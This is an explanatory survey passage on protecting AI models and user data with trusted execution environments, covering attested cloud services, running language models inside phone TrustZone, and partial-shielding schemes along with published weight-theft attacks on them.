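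The most powerful edge hardware can be the same as cloud hardware. NVIDIA lists the RTX PRO 6000, a GPU that companies can install on their own premises, among its products with confidential computing, and Google Cloud rents out confidential machines with the same GPU. The loss of about 10% that Yin and Wang reported on this card does not depend on where the card is. Whether a machine can handle the overhead of protection therefore depends on its resources rather than its location.

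Location still determines who can attack the machine, because a customer can reach the card's external memory in their own office but not in Google's data center. The workstation also needs a server processor with TDX or SEV-SNP.

### Sending the request to an attested server

A connected device can avoid most of this overhead by sending demanding requests to a data center. The device only has to verify the signatures in the server's attestation before it releases any data, and then encrypt the request. The server handles the rest, and the model's weights stay out of the device owner's reach. However, the user then needs protection from the server's operator.

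Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 and at first ran it only on servers with its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the service. It must keep no user data after it answers, and technical controls must enforce its promises. Administrators must have no special access while it runs, attackers must not be able to single out one user's requests, and outside researchers must be able to check the privacy claims.

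In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google Cloud, using Intel TDX, confidential NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple treats everything there from the firmware to the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base, rather than relying on confidential computing alone, and promises to publish all the software for inspection. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google developed open-source host software for this purpose. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the service, which should prevent someone from using a key stolen from a secondhand server, as in the TEE.fail attack.

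The protections were not complete when Apple announced the expansion, and Apple planned to add the rest gradually during a summer preview. In July, it added a notice for features that send data to Google's servers (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*). The new operating system, iOS 27, was out by mid-September (Klosowski, 2026, *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*).

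Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on its own TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how a request from a phone reaches them:

1. A separate server checks the device and issues an anonymous token, so the user's identity does not travel with the request.
2. A relay that another company operates hides the phone's network address.
3. The phone opens an encrypted channel to a front-end server in an AMD confidential virtual machine and checks its attestation.
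4. The front-end server passes the request over encrypted channels to other attested machines, including the TPUs.
5. The system returns the answer and discards the data at the end of the session.

The phone checks only the front-end server and relies on Google's internal systems to check the others. Google describes the TPU machines as a "hardened" platform with protections comparable to those of a typical TEE. The machines allow no command-line access, even for administrators. NCC Group (2025), a security company that Google hired, spent 100 person-days on its review, which did not cover the AMD platform or the phone apps. Users therefore had to trust Google more than the phrase "not even Google can see the data" suggests.

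*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google had published more evidence by September 2026: an updated technical description, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Google also plans to let the service remember information between sessions. It would store that information encrypted, with the keys only on the user's devices, and a secure enclave would decrypt it briefly for each request. An attacker would have more to steal from this service than from one that deletes everything, so protecting those keys will be very important.

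Neither service can help a drone that loses its connection or a car that has to brake within milliseconds. Apple and Google still run smaller models on the phone, where the weights remain in the phone owner's possession.

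## Can a whole model run inside an edge device's trusted environment?

To keep a model's weights from the phone's owner, the phone has to run the model inside its own TEE, usually TrustZone. Researchers have done this on small Arm boards with eight-billion-parameter language models, which produced tokens only a few percent more slowly than without protection. The hard part is getting several gigabytes of weights and an accelerator into TrustZone's secure world, which normally runs much smaller programs.

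### What TrustZone can protect

One hardware controller controls access to TrustZone's eight memory regions, and another controls access to devices. If the NPU is in the secure world, normal-world software cannot access its control registers, and its interrupts (signals that a job has finished) go to the secure operating system. Only devices in the secure world can read secure memory.

These rules suit programs that manage keys or check the operating system for tampering. OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world, offers only 32 MB of memory, according to *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025). A phone maker can easily set that much aside at start-up. Llama-3-8B, which Wang and colleagues ran on the Orange Pi, needs about 260 times as much. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues,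 2026) reports that a phone with 16 GB of memory was using 8.83 GB right after start-up, so permanently reserving memory for such a model would leave too little for everything else.

Borrowing the memory only when someone uses the model is slow because each region must be contiguous. Linux scatters application data across memory in 4 KB pages, so to clear 8 GB it may have to move up to two million pages and update the page tables. On the Orange Pi, this took up to 4.2 of the 11.6 seconds that a restart added before the first token. Starting the serving software took 2.3 seconds and decrypting the weights took 0.9. Reading the weights from storage accounts for most of the rest. The NPU processes prompts 12.5 times as fast as the board's processor, so using it would cut the time for a 512-token prompt from 164 seconds to about 13.

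An independent developer who wants to run a model in TrustZone's secure world also needs the device manufacturer's cooperation. *T-Edge* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that secure-world programs normally ship with the operating system and firmware in a single image, which the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer has reason to be cautious, because one compromised program can endanger the whole secure world.

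### Loading the weights while the model computes

TZ-LLM, the system that Wang and colleagues built to remove these delays, loads the weights while the model is already working. A model's layers run in a fixed order, so the software knows which weights it will need next. The designers call this pipelined restoration, and it works as follows:

1. **Restore the software.** The secure-world program reads a saved copy of the serving software's initial state from storage, which replaces most of the 2.3-second start.
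2. **Request memory.** The secure operating system asks Linux for a block of memory directly after the block it already holds. It checks the address that Linux returns, because an attacker may control Linux.
3. **Load the weights.** Linux reads the encrypted weights for the next part of the model straight into this block, which is still unprotected. The weights need no separate bounce buffer.
4. **Protect and decrypt.** The secure operating system extends the protected region over the block. The program then decrypts the weights with a key that no other program can obtain.
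5. **Compute.** The NPU and processor run that part of the model while the system prepares the weights for the following parts.
6. **Release the memory.** After the answer, the system erases and returns memory from the end of the region as Linux needs it. The weights of the early layers stay longest, so the next answer can start at once.

The order of release keeps the region contiguous, as TrustZone requires, and retains the weights that the model will need first.

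The processor is often the bottleneck, because it has to move pages, decrypt weights and do part of the model's arithmetic. TZ-LLM gives priority to arithmetic that is ready to run. If there is none, the processor prepares the weights the model will need soonest. TZ-LLM also splits page moves and decryption into small pieces so it can interrupt them when arithmetic becomes ready. The time to first token was at most 10.4% above the theoretical minimum for any schedule.

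### Sharing the NPU between the two worlds

Moving the whole NPU driver into the secure world would add more than 60,000 lines of code to the trusted computing base, and every switch would still take 32 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues instead divided the driver's work. The normal-world driver still handles scheduling and power management, and a secure driver of about 1,000 lines only starts and finishes the protected jobs. A protected job goes through these steps:

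1. The secure driver prepares the job's commands and data in secure memory. It then places an empty "shadow" job in the normal-world driver's queue.
2. When the shadow job's turn comes, the normal-world driver hands the NPU to the secure driver.
3. The secure driver blocks normal-world access to the NPU's control registers and redirects its interrupts to the secure world.
4. It waits for any normal-world job to finish before it lets the NPU read secure memory. Without this wait, an attacker could start a job just before the switch and use it to copy the weights.
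5. It checks that it prepared the job itself, that the job has not run before and that it is next in sequence. It then starts the job.
6. When the job finishes, the secure driver returns the NPU to the normal world, and the other driver moves on to the next job in the queue.

The untrusted driver can delay a protected job but cannot change, repeat or reorder it. Ordinary applications can keep using the NPU between protected jobs, without a long delay at each switch. When a language model and an image-recognition program shared the NPU, protection slowed the image program by at most a further 3.8% and the language model by at most 3.0%.

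### How much time the protection adds

Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of realistic prompts. How large the overhead looks depends on the unprotected system chosen for comparison:

| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Decoding speed |
|---|---|---|
| The simple secure version, which restarts each time and uses only the processor | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
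| An unprotected model that loads its weights from storage each time | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer on two sets of prompts; an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on the third | 1.3–4.9% slower |

The decoding result is the most encouraging, because nearly all of the preparation is done before decoding starts. The remaining work is mostly communication between the two drivers.

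For some prompts, TZ-LLM adds more to the time to first token than the average suggests. Compared with loading from storage, it took 22.2% to 55.3% longer with 128-token prompts and 10.2% to 15.2% longer with 512-token prompts. With a long prompt, the processor can prepare weights while the NPU is busy. With a very short prompt, it can do so while the system waits for storage, which takes up most of the time. With a medium-length prompt, neither period is long enough for the processor to finish this work without delaying the first token.

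Loading from storage is a fair comparison for a model that someone uses a few times a day, since the phone would probably remove it from memory between uses. For an assistant that answers every few minutes, an unprotected phone might keep the model in memory, and the protected phone would then seem much slower. The overhead compared with a model already in memory reached 8.5 times in the worst case. Keeping some of the weights in secure memory reduces this delay but leaves less memory for other applications.

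TZ-LLM also has trouble with mixture-of-experts models. It cannot know in advance which experts a token will need, so it loads all of them.

Because TrustZone leaves memory unencrypted, TZ-LLM cannot protect against tapping the memory wires or against cold-boot attacks, which read what the memory chips still hold after a restart. The design also does not defend against side channels, and it adds two. Linux supplies the memory, so the size of each array of weights is visible to it, as is the duration of each protected NPU job. These could reveal the model's structure, though not the values of its weights.

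### Protecting memory one page at a time

FlexServe, by Wu and colleagues, instead protects pages wherever they are in memory, so nothing has to move. A small monitor runs beneath Linux and maintains a second page table, through which all of Linux's memory accesses pass. To protect a page, the monitor deletes its entry from this table so that Linux can no longer reach it, and also removes the page from the tables that devices use to access memory directly.

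On a NanoPC-T6 board, FlexServe obtained 8 GB of protected memory in 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds when the memory had to be one contiguous block. It switched the NPU between modes in 0.21 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues also compared FlexServe with a secure system that used the NPU and loaded weights during computation, but needed contiguous memory. FlexServe produced the first token 1.85 times as fast on average. The other system resembles TZ-LLM, but they did not test TZ-LLM itself. FlexServe decoded 0.57% to 6.29% slower than without protection, a slowdown similar to TZ-LLM's.

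FlexServe also lets the secure world return memory to the normal world. Linux determines how much it needs back, and the secure program selects which pages to release. When the secure world kept 8 GB without returning any, the throughput of a database in the normal world fell 43%, from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. With FlexServe, ordinary applications kept 97.2% of their normal speed in a test where they took turns with the language model.

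Wang and colleagues had considered a second page table but rejected it because it slows ordinary applications while it is on, by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst in their measurements. FlexServe's monitor switches the table off when nobody is using the model and needs about 3 milliseconds to switch it back on. But as Wang and colleagues point out, switching off such a table exposes whatever is still in the protected pages, so the system has to erase the weights first. A phone apparently can't both avoid the slowdown and keep the weights ready for the next question.

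The protected virtual machines on some Android phones are another option. The ASGARD system runs models inside one of these virtual machines, which has direct access to the NPU. Wu and colleagues object that each virtual machine needs its own operating system, which uses more memory.

None of this protects a prompt that an ordinary application sends. An attacker who has taken over the phone's operating system can read the prompt before it enters the secure world and the answer after it leaves. FlexServe protects both only when the request comes from another secure-world program. This gap hardly matters to a model owner worried about theft, but it leaves users' prompts and answers exposed to malicious software.

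### Earlier ways to give the secure world an accelerator

StrongBox, a design for phone and board GPUs, keeps one GPU driver in the normal world and protects individual jobs. *StrongBox* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports an overhead of 4.70% to 15.26% on an unmodified Arm Mali GPU. Wang and colleagues note that StrongBox reserves a fixed area of secure memory and leaves the software that directs the model in the normal world, where an attacker could alter it. StrongBox also has to encrypt and decrypt data that moves between the worlds.

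SecDeep permanently assigns the accelerator to the secure world. According to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), SecDeep protects the integrity of both the model and the software that runs it. But the permanent assignment means ordinary applications cannot use the accelerator, which is acceptable in a single-purpose device such as a security camera, but hardly in a phone.

Another approach keeps the GPU's software out of the secure world. A Mali GPU's supporting program alone is 48 MB and relies on operating-system functions that the secure world lacks. In *GPUReplay* (Park, 2021), a developer runs the model once with the full software and records every command and memory change that reaches the GPU. A 50 KB program then replays the recording with new input data. This works for many neural networks because they run the same GPU jobs in the same order each time.

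The recording has to come from exactly the same GPU model, and there were about 80 in use in phones. Park and Lin (2021), in *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone*, solved this by dividing the recording between a cloud server and the device:

1. The secure world takes control of the GPU and asks a trusted server to prepare a recording.
2. The server runs the GPU's normal software, although it has no GPU of its own. It sends each command over the network to the device's GPU and logs the response.
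3. The server signs the recording and returns it. It never receives the weights or the user's data, because it only needs to observe the commands.
4. The secure world checks the signature and replays the recording whenever the user runs the model.

A simple version took up to 795 seconds to make one recording over a simulated cellular connection, because the software had to wait for thousands of replies. Park and Lin reduced the average to 30 seconds, or 18 over Wi-Fi, by grouping commands and predicting the GPU's responses. Replaying six image-recognition networks took between 68% less and 3% more time than running them normally without protection. Replay saves time by leaving out the GPU's software. Park and Lin report an average saving of 25% in both the earlier paper and the published version (Park and Lin, 2023), but the earlier paper's times for the six networks give an average of only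 about 20%.

A protected model can therefore run faster than an unprotected one. The result does not carry over easily to language models, whose prompts vary in length and whose key-value cache grows with every token. A developer might need to make many recordings or pad the data to fixed sizes. The prototype also reserved the GPU's memory permanently, which would be impractical on a phone for a model of several gigabytes.

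### Shrinking the model until it fits

A small enough model needs none of these arrangements. In *TEE-X*, Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) compressed image-recognition models to run in TrustZone on the processor of an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier board.

The method replaces a large matrix of weights with the product of two thin ones. A 400 by 400 matrix has 160,000 weights, while a 400 by 100 matrix and a 100 by 400 matrix have 80,000 in total and need half as many multiplications. The product only approximates the original matrix, so the designers first add noise to each layer to measure how much accuracy drops. They use wider matrices for the more sensitive layers and narrower ones for the rest. They then train the new matrices to imitate the original model and store most of the weights in 4 bits each. They also use processor instructions that multiply four numbers at once.

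On a simple test with ten kinds of image, the DeiT-Small model shrank from 82.66 MB to 3.48 MB, and its accuracy fell from 97.29% to 96.48%. The smaller model used at most 21.91 MB of memory while running, which would fit within OP-TEE's 32 MB. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 categories, accuracy fell from 79.72% to 76.44%, a loss that may be acceptable for sorting photos but is harder to justify in a medical device.

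Wilson and colleagues describe the speed as comparable to a GPU's, at 1.08 seconds per image against 1.02 on the board's GPU. But a GPU of this kind should classify a small image far faster than that, so the comparison probably reflects slow GPU software. A second per image is also far too slow for live video. Compression accounts for only part of the speedup. Faster processor instructions alone cut the full-size model's time in the secure world from 4.43 seconds to 1.80, with no loss of accuracy.

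A language model is unlikely to shrink 23-fold, as DeiT-Small did. A factor of eight in that reduction came from storing weights in 4 bits instead of 32, and the Llama model in TZ-LLM, already cut from 16 bits to 8, has less to gain from this. Even a 23-fold reduction would leave it with more than 300 MB of weights.

### What Arm's newer architecture changes

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), introduced in 2021, adds two worlds to TrustZone's two. The realm world holds confidential virtual machines, called realms, and the root world holds the firmware that controls the other worlds. According to *CCX* (2026), the main change to memory is a table that records which world each page belongs to, which the firmware can update while the device runs. A realm can therefore grow page by page, and its memory doesn't have to be contiguous or reserved at start-up.

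Realms and the secure world cannot read each other's memory, so a flaw in the phone maker's secure software would not expose a model in a realm, nor would the model's software expose the phone's keys if it were flawed. CCA also provides attestation, which the design tested by Abdollahi and colleagues uses to protect the weights. The phone creates a realm from a publicly available image, and the model's owner sends the weights only after checking the realm's attestation report. The image can include an expiry date or a limit on the number of answers. With these protections, the owner depends much less on the phone maker.

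Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight models in a realm, using only the processor. The models ranged from a 9 MB image-recognition network to TinyLlama, a language model of about 1.2 GB. The realm executed 17% to 22% more instructions than an ordinary virtual machine, mainly because each interrupt must pass through an extra layer of trusted software. These figures come from Arm's simulator, which counts instructions accurately but does not reproduce memory and cache timing, so they don't measure speed. The researchers present them only as a first estimate.

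Another experiment measured how well an attacker could tell whether a particular image was in the training data. Hiding the weights in a realm reduced the attacker's success rate by 8.3 percentage points on average. In a few tests the attack worked better without the weights, so the realm protects the weights much more clearly than it protects the training data.

CCA's basic rules bar accelerators from realm memory unless the accelerator checks the page table itself. *ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a realm could still use one. For a GPU or NPU on the same chip as the processor, as in a phone, the chip maker has to build in the check, and the accelerator can then work on the realm's data without copying it. For a separate card, ACAI puts the shared data in normal-world memory but hides it from normal-world software by using two versions of the page table, one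 for processor cores and one for devices. Another set of tables stops other devices from reading the data.

In simulation, ACAI's shared memory had an average overhead of 0.7 times, compared with 49 times when software encrypted every transfer. That is a strong argument against software encryption, but the tests used a separate GPU and an FPGA. CAGE, a later design that Abdollahi and colleagues cite, is closer to a phone's hardware because it supports GPUs that share the processor's memory. Like TZ-LLM, it gives the untrusted driver shadow tasks to schedule in place of the real ones.

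It is unclear whether any phone or board on sale lets developers create CCA realms. Sridhara and colleagues found no processors with CCA in production in 2023, and Abdollahi and colleagues found no compatible hardware in 2025. Wang and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that mobile devices still lacked hardware for confidential virtual machines. CCA therefore remains a promising design, but its overhead for on-device models has not been measured.

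### Can an edge device afford this protection?

Loss of speed is no longer a good argument against running a language model in an edge device's TEE. TZ-LLM slows decoding by 1.3% to 4.9%, less than the 6.8% that Zhu and colleagues measured on a confidential H100 with one user. TZ-LLM's percentage is small partly because each token already takes a long time on a slow board, so a short delay adds proportionally little.

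Phones have faster NPUs than these boards, and this could make protection look worse. A faster NPU finishes the prompt sooner and leaves less time in which to hide the loading and decryption of weights. Neither TZ-LLM nor FlexServe measured the effect on battery life or heat.

Memory remains the larger problem. TZ-LLM and FlexServe make it easier to borrow 8 GB, but that much memory still has to be available, and when it isn't, people using the model or other applications have to wait. A smaller model such as TinyLlama, which needs about 1 GB for its weights, is much easier to fit on a modern phone, but its answers are less useful and its weights are less valuable to a thief.

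The comparison with an H100 also makes the boards look better than they are, because their unencrypted memory is easier to probe than the H100's on-package memory. Memory encryption would remove much of this disadvantage. In Xuan and colleagues' simulations, encryption with integrity checks slowed an edge chip by between 2.9% and 21.1%, depending on the design, so a well-designed chip might keep the total slowdown below 10%. Sridhara and colleagues describe memory encryption as part of CCA, but TEE.fail showed that some forms of it fail against a cheap interposer. A model's owner would need to know which form a phone uses before trusting it with valuable weights.

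## Is it enough to shield only part of the model?

Running a whole language model in an edge device's TEE requires gigabytes of protected memory and a way to share the accelerator. Many researchers have instead kept only the part of the network that seems most sensitive in the TEE and run the rest on an ordinary accelerator, which the attacker may control. These designs are much faster than running everything on a processor inside a TEE, but most of the designs that researchers have attacked failed to keep the model secret.

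### Slalom and the hidden input

The idea of shielding only part of a model came from work on the cloud. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) estimated that a GPU ran neural networks at least 50 times as fast as an SGX enclave on a desktop processor. Nearly all the computation in such networks is linear, meaning it multiplies an input by a fixed matrix of weights. Non-linear steps made up only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image-recognition network. Slalom sends every linear layer to the GPU and keeps the non-linear steps in the enclave.

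The enclave hides each layer's input by adding a random mask. For example, a layer might have two inputs and two outputs and use arithmetic modulo 101, where numbers wrap around at 101 as hours do at 12. If its weight matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3) and its input x is (3, 5), the correct output is xW = (3×2 + 5×4, 3×1 + 5×3) = (26, 18).

1. In advance, the enclave picks a random mask r = (60, 90) and calculates its effect, rW = (480, 330), which is (76, 27) modulo 101.
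2. When the input arrives, the enclave adds the mask and sends (63, 95) to the GPU. Any other input could have produced the same pair with a different mask, so the GPU learns nothing about x.
3. The GPU multiplies by W and returns (506, 348), or (1, 45) modulo 101.
4. The enclave subtracts the mask's effect and gets (−75, 18), which is (26, 18) modulo 101.

This works because (x + r)W = xW + rW. Calculating rW takes as much arithmetic as calculating xW, and each mask r is safe for only one use, so Slalom must calculate a new rW each time. It does this in quiet periods between requests.

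The GPU might also return a wrong answer. To catch this, the enclave uses a check that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. It picks a secret random vector, say s = (7, 4), and calculates Ws = (18, 40) in advance. If the output is correct, its dot product with s equals the input's dot product with Ws. Here, 26×7 + 18×4 = 254 and 3×18 + 5×40 = 254, so the output passes. If the GPU had returned (2, 45), the enclave would have unmasked it to (27, 18), and the first sum would have been 261, not 254.

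For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the check needs 8,192 multiplications instead of about 16.8 million. A wrong answer in the small example has at most a 1 in 101 chance of passing, because s is hidden from the GPU. Slalom uses larger numbers and checks every layer twice, which reduces the chance to less than 1 in 22 billion for a network with 50 layers.

With both masking and checking, Slalom processed images 4 to 11 times as fast as the enclave alone, but still at no more than about 22% of the unprotected GPU's speed.

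Slalom hides the inputs but not the weights, because the GPU needs the weights to do the multiplication. This suits a cloud provider that runs its own model on customers' data, but not a phone, where the weights need protection. As Oesch and colleagues point out, checking a computation and keeping a model secret are different goals. Language models are also harder to shield this way because attention multiplies two matrices that both depend on the prompt, so the enclave can't calculate a mask's effect in advance.

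### DarkneTZ and the last layers

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) applied the compromise to edge devices. It ran a network's first layers in the normal world and its last layers in TrustZone, on a HiKey 960 board with 16 MB of secure memory. The main concern was membership inference, which means working out which images were in the training data. The last layers reveal the most about membership because they are the most specific to the training task.

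Hiding only the last layer made the attack little better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the share of the attacker's "member" verdicts that were correct fell from 88.3% to 50.6%. For AlexNet, it fell from 84.7% to 51.1%. Hiding the first layers instead made little difference.

With one layer in TrustZone, inference used about 3% more processor time and power and no extra memory. The paper's summary gives an overhead of up to 10% when the secure memory holds as many layers as possible, but that figure is for training. A single inference in that configuration took up to 10 times as much processor time, mostly to start the secure program and allocate its memory. Later inferences avoid this delay if the program stays loaded. All these tests ran on the board's processor, without an accelerator.

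### Disguising the weights

DarkneTZ leaves most of the weights readable. Other designs disguise the weights before they leave the TEE and correct the accelerator's output afterwards. For example, the TEE could swap the two columns of W and multiply them by the secret factors 10 and 3, which gives the columns (10, 30) and (6, 12). For the input (3, 5), the accelerator returns (180, 78). The TEE then needs only two divisions, by 10 and 3, and a swap to recover the original result, (26, 18).

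*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that seven published designs disguise weights with just four operations: reordering columns, rescaling them, changing a small share of the entries, and adding a low-rank matrix. A low-rank matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so it is easy to subtract again.

Disguises of this kind work poorly with quantization, which stores weights as small integers with a shared scale factor. With 8 bits, weights between −1 and 1 come in steps of about 0.008. If a disguise makes some columns 100 times as large and the matrix still has one scale factor, the steps grow to about 0.8, and rounding destroys most of the other columns. According to Wang and colleagues, the designers of a system called TSQP pointed out this incompatibility and dealt with it by training the model with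 quantization in mind, so the model's owner can't simply disguise a finished model. This is a serious drawback on phones, where a language model often fits only if it is quantized.

### The attack with a public model

Most private models start as public ones. A company downloads a model that someone else has trained on general data and then trains it further on its own. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, asked how much this helps a thief. They reviewed earlier designs, sorted ten of them into five types and attacked one of each type:

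1. The attacker works out which public model the private one came from and downloads it.
2. The attacker copies all the weights that the TEE leaves exposed into the public model. If the weights are disguised, the attacker first uses the public model to undo the disguise.
3. The attacker sends the protected model a few inputs, fewer than 1% as many as its training set contained, and trains the copy on the answers.

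The main tests covered three image-recognition networks and four sets of images. The table gives the accuracy of the stolen copy for one of the 12 combinations, ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100. The last column, based on the averages for all 12, shows each design's security on a scale from 0% (as secure as full shielding) to 100% (as insecure as no shielding).

| Design | What the TEE holds | Accuracy of stolen ResNet18 | Protection lost, all tests |
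|---|---|---|---|
| Full shielding | Everything | 15.4% | 0% |
| SOTER | A random fifth of the layers; the rest are rescaled | 79.3% | 84% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.1% | 89% |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights, and non-linear steps | 74.8% | 89% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.0% | 92% |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps; the rest are disguised | 78.5% | 100% |
| No shielding | Nothing | 81.6% | 100% |

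DarkneTZ's defense against membership inference also largely failed. On the same ResNet18, the attack was right 81.1% of the time, compared with 82.8% without shielding. Mo and colleagues' attacker had no access to the shielded layer, but Zhang and colleagues' attacker rebuilt it from the public model and examined the copy.

Shielding more of the network makes theft harder, but how much must be shielded is hard to predict. A design that hides the last layers had to keep 82% of the computation in the TEE, on average, to make theft as hard as under full shielding. For AlexNet, the share was 39% with one set of images and 100% with another. A design that hides the largest weights had to keep 91% of the computation in the TEE. These results cast doubt on SEAL's finding that encrypting about half of the weights is enough, since the attacker in SEAL's test had no public model.

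### Training a private part that can be separated

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to dividing the model after training. If a company first trains the whole model on private data, every weight contains some private information. Their design, TEESlice, divides the model before training. It keeps a public model's weights fixed and adds small private layers, called slices, between its layers. Only the slices are trained on the private data. The training program repeatedly removes the least important slices as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

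The TEE then runs the slices and the non-linear steps, while the GPU runs the public model's linear layers. As in Slalom, the TEE masks the GPU's inputs and checks its results with Freivalds' algorithm. An attacker can read the weights on the GPU, but they are already public.

The slices averaged 5% of the computation. Stolen copies were 1.23 times as accurate as under full shielding, compared with at least 3.76 times for the earlier designs. The protected models' own accuracy hardly changed on average, though ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9% to 76.8%. On a desktop computer with SGX and a GTX 1080 GPU, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, compared with 2 to 8 for the enclave alone and 103 to 495 for the unprotected GPU. The GPU's computation took only 3% of TEESlice's running time, and the enclave's work and moving data back and forth took the rest.

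Zhang and colleagues also tested TEESlice on BART, a small language model, using three text-classification tasks. The stolen copies averaged 55.5% accuracy, about the same as under full shielding (56.1%) and far below the 81.5% without shielding.

### Attacks on language models in 2026

Newer designs, which target language models, have not proved much more secure. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, exploits the fact that rescaling a column does not change its direction. In the example above, the disguised column (10, 30) has the same 1:3 ratio as the original (1, 3). If the public model has a column close to (1.1, 2.9), the attacker can match it to the disguised column.

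Low-rank masks hide this ratio at first, so several designs also change their masks regularly. But each change gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights. Collapse compares four of these versions to identify and remove the mask.

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on an image model and on three language models, BERT and two versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The stolen copies averaged 90.0% to 90.6% accuracy against five published designs and a combination of all four operations, compared with 91.1% for copies of an unprotected model and 62.5% for copies made without any of the private weights. By the measure in the table, the attack removed 96% to 98% of these designs' protection. All the tasks were classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive, so the result may not hold exactly for a model that writes long answers.

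The same paper proposes a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns together, so that no column keeps its direction. It reduced the stolen copies' average accuracy to 62.2%, about the same as without the private weights. But on one sentiment test, the copy of the smaller Qwen model still reached 67%, compared with 51% without those weights. Zhou and colleagues tested this defense only against the existing version of Collapse and do not claim that it is secure in general. Given how earlier disguises fared, it would be unwise to rely on this one before someone has designed an attack specifically for it.

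Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, found a different weakness that can be exploited without a public model. TransLinkGuard, a design for language models, secretly reorders the weights, so the TEE must put each layer's input in the matching order. The TEE masks the input first so that an observer cannot see the order. For every token, it needs the effect of a new mask, which takes a full matrix multiplication. Producing the first token this way took 187 seconds with Llama-3 8B on an SGX processor and an A100 GPU.

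Storing ten masks with their effects and mixing them in random proportions reduced the wait to 3.6 seconds, but the mixtures are not random enough. If the TEE stored only one mask, (1, 2), and used random multiples of it, every masked input would have the form (x₁ + a, x₂ + 2a). Twice the first number minus the second is 2x₁ − x₂, whatever the value of a. An attacker can cancel ten stored masks in a similar way, which leaves very little of a 14,336-number input hidden.

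The attacker controls the GPU, so they can feed chosen numbers into the TEE and see where they come out. Recovering the secret order took 6.2 minutes for one layer of Llama-3 8B. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of a model with 405 billion parameters took 101 minutes. Storing more masks lengthens the attack only in proportion to the number of masks.

SOTER and TSQP detect tampering by hiding test inputs among the real ones, but each builds all its tests from a small stored set. Saini and colleagues could pick out the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. Freivalds' check does not have this weakness because its secret vector never leaves the TEE.

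The attacks ran on simulations of these systems, and the one on TransLinkGuard assumes that its operator takes the shortcut. Slalom's single-use masks would prevent that attack, but they need a lot of storage. Storing the masks' effects for just one matrix in each layer of Llama-3 8B would take about 0.5 MB per token at four bytes per number, or half a gigabyte for a 1,024-token prompt.

### When partial shielding costs less

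Partial shielding is fast only in comparison with a TEE that has no accelerator. In Saini and colleagues' tests, Llama-3 8B produced 240 tokens per second without protection and 18 with partial shielding, even with the insecure shortcut. Zhou and colleagues' prototype took 903 milliseconds to run one of BERT's 12 blocks, and the GPU was computing for less than 5 milliseconds of that time. Better software would reduce these delays, but data would still have to cross between the TEE and the accelerator at every layer.

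By contrast, TZ-LLM slowed decoding by less than 5% with the whole model in TrustZone. The comparison is rough, because the speed gap between an A100 and its TEE is much larger than the gap between a board's NPU and its TEE. Even in the slower results, a single confidential GPU in the cloud lost about 40% of its throughput, compared with at least 78% for Slalom. Where the TEE can include the accelerator, protecting the whole model is therefore safer and faster than protecting part of it.

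Partial shielding still makes sense on devices where the TEE cannot take control of the accelerator or has only a few megabytes of memory. Slalom can protect a user's input to a model whose weights are not secret. DarkneTZ can keep a model's confidence scores from leaving the device with little overhead, but Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded using only the final labels. TEESlice has the best evidence for keeping weights secret, at least for image-recognition networks that build on a public model.

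Zhang and colleagues suggest extending TEESlice to large language models with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. These additions can be up to 10,000 times smaller than the model, so they would fit in almost any TEE. But the TEE would still have to mask everything it sends to the accelerator, because readable activations would reveal the private weights, as in SEAL. Designers would again have to choose between slow fresh masks, bulky single-use ones and unsafe shortcuts. The method also doesn't help a developer who has trained a model from scratch, because all of that model's weights are private.
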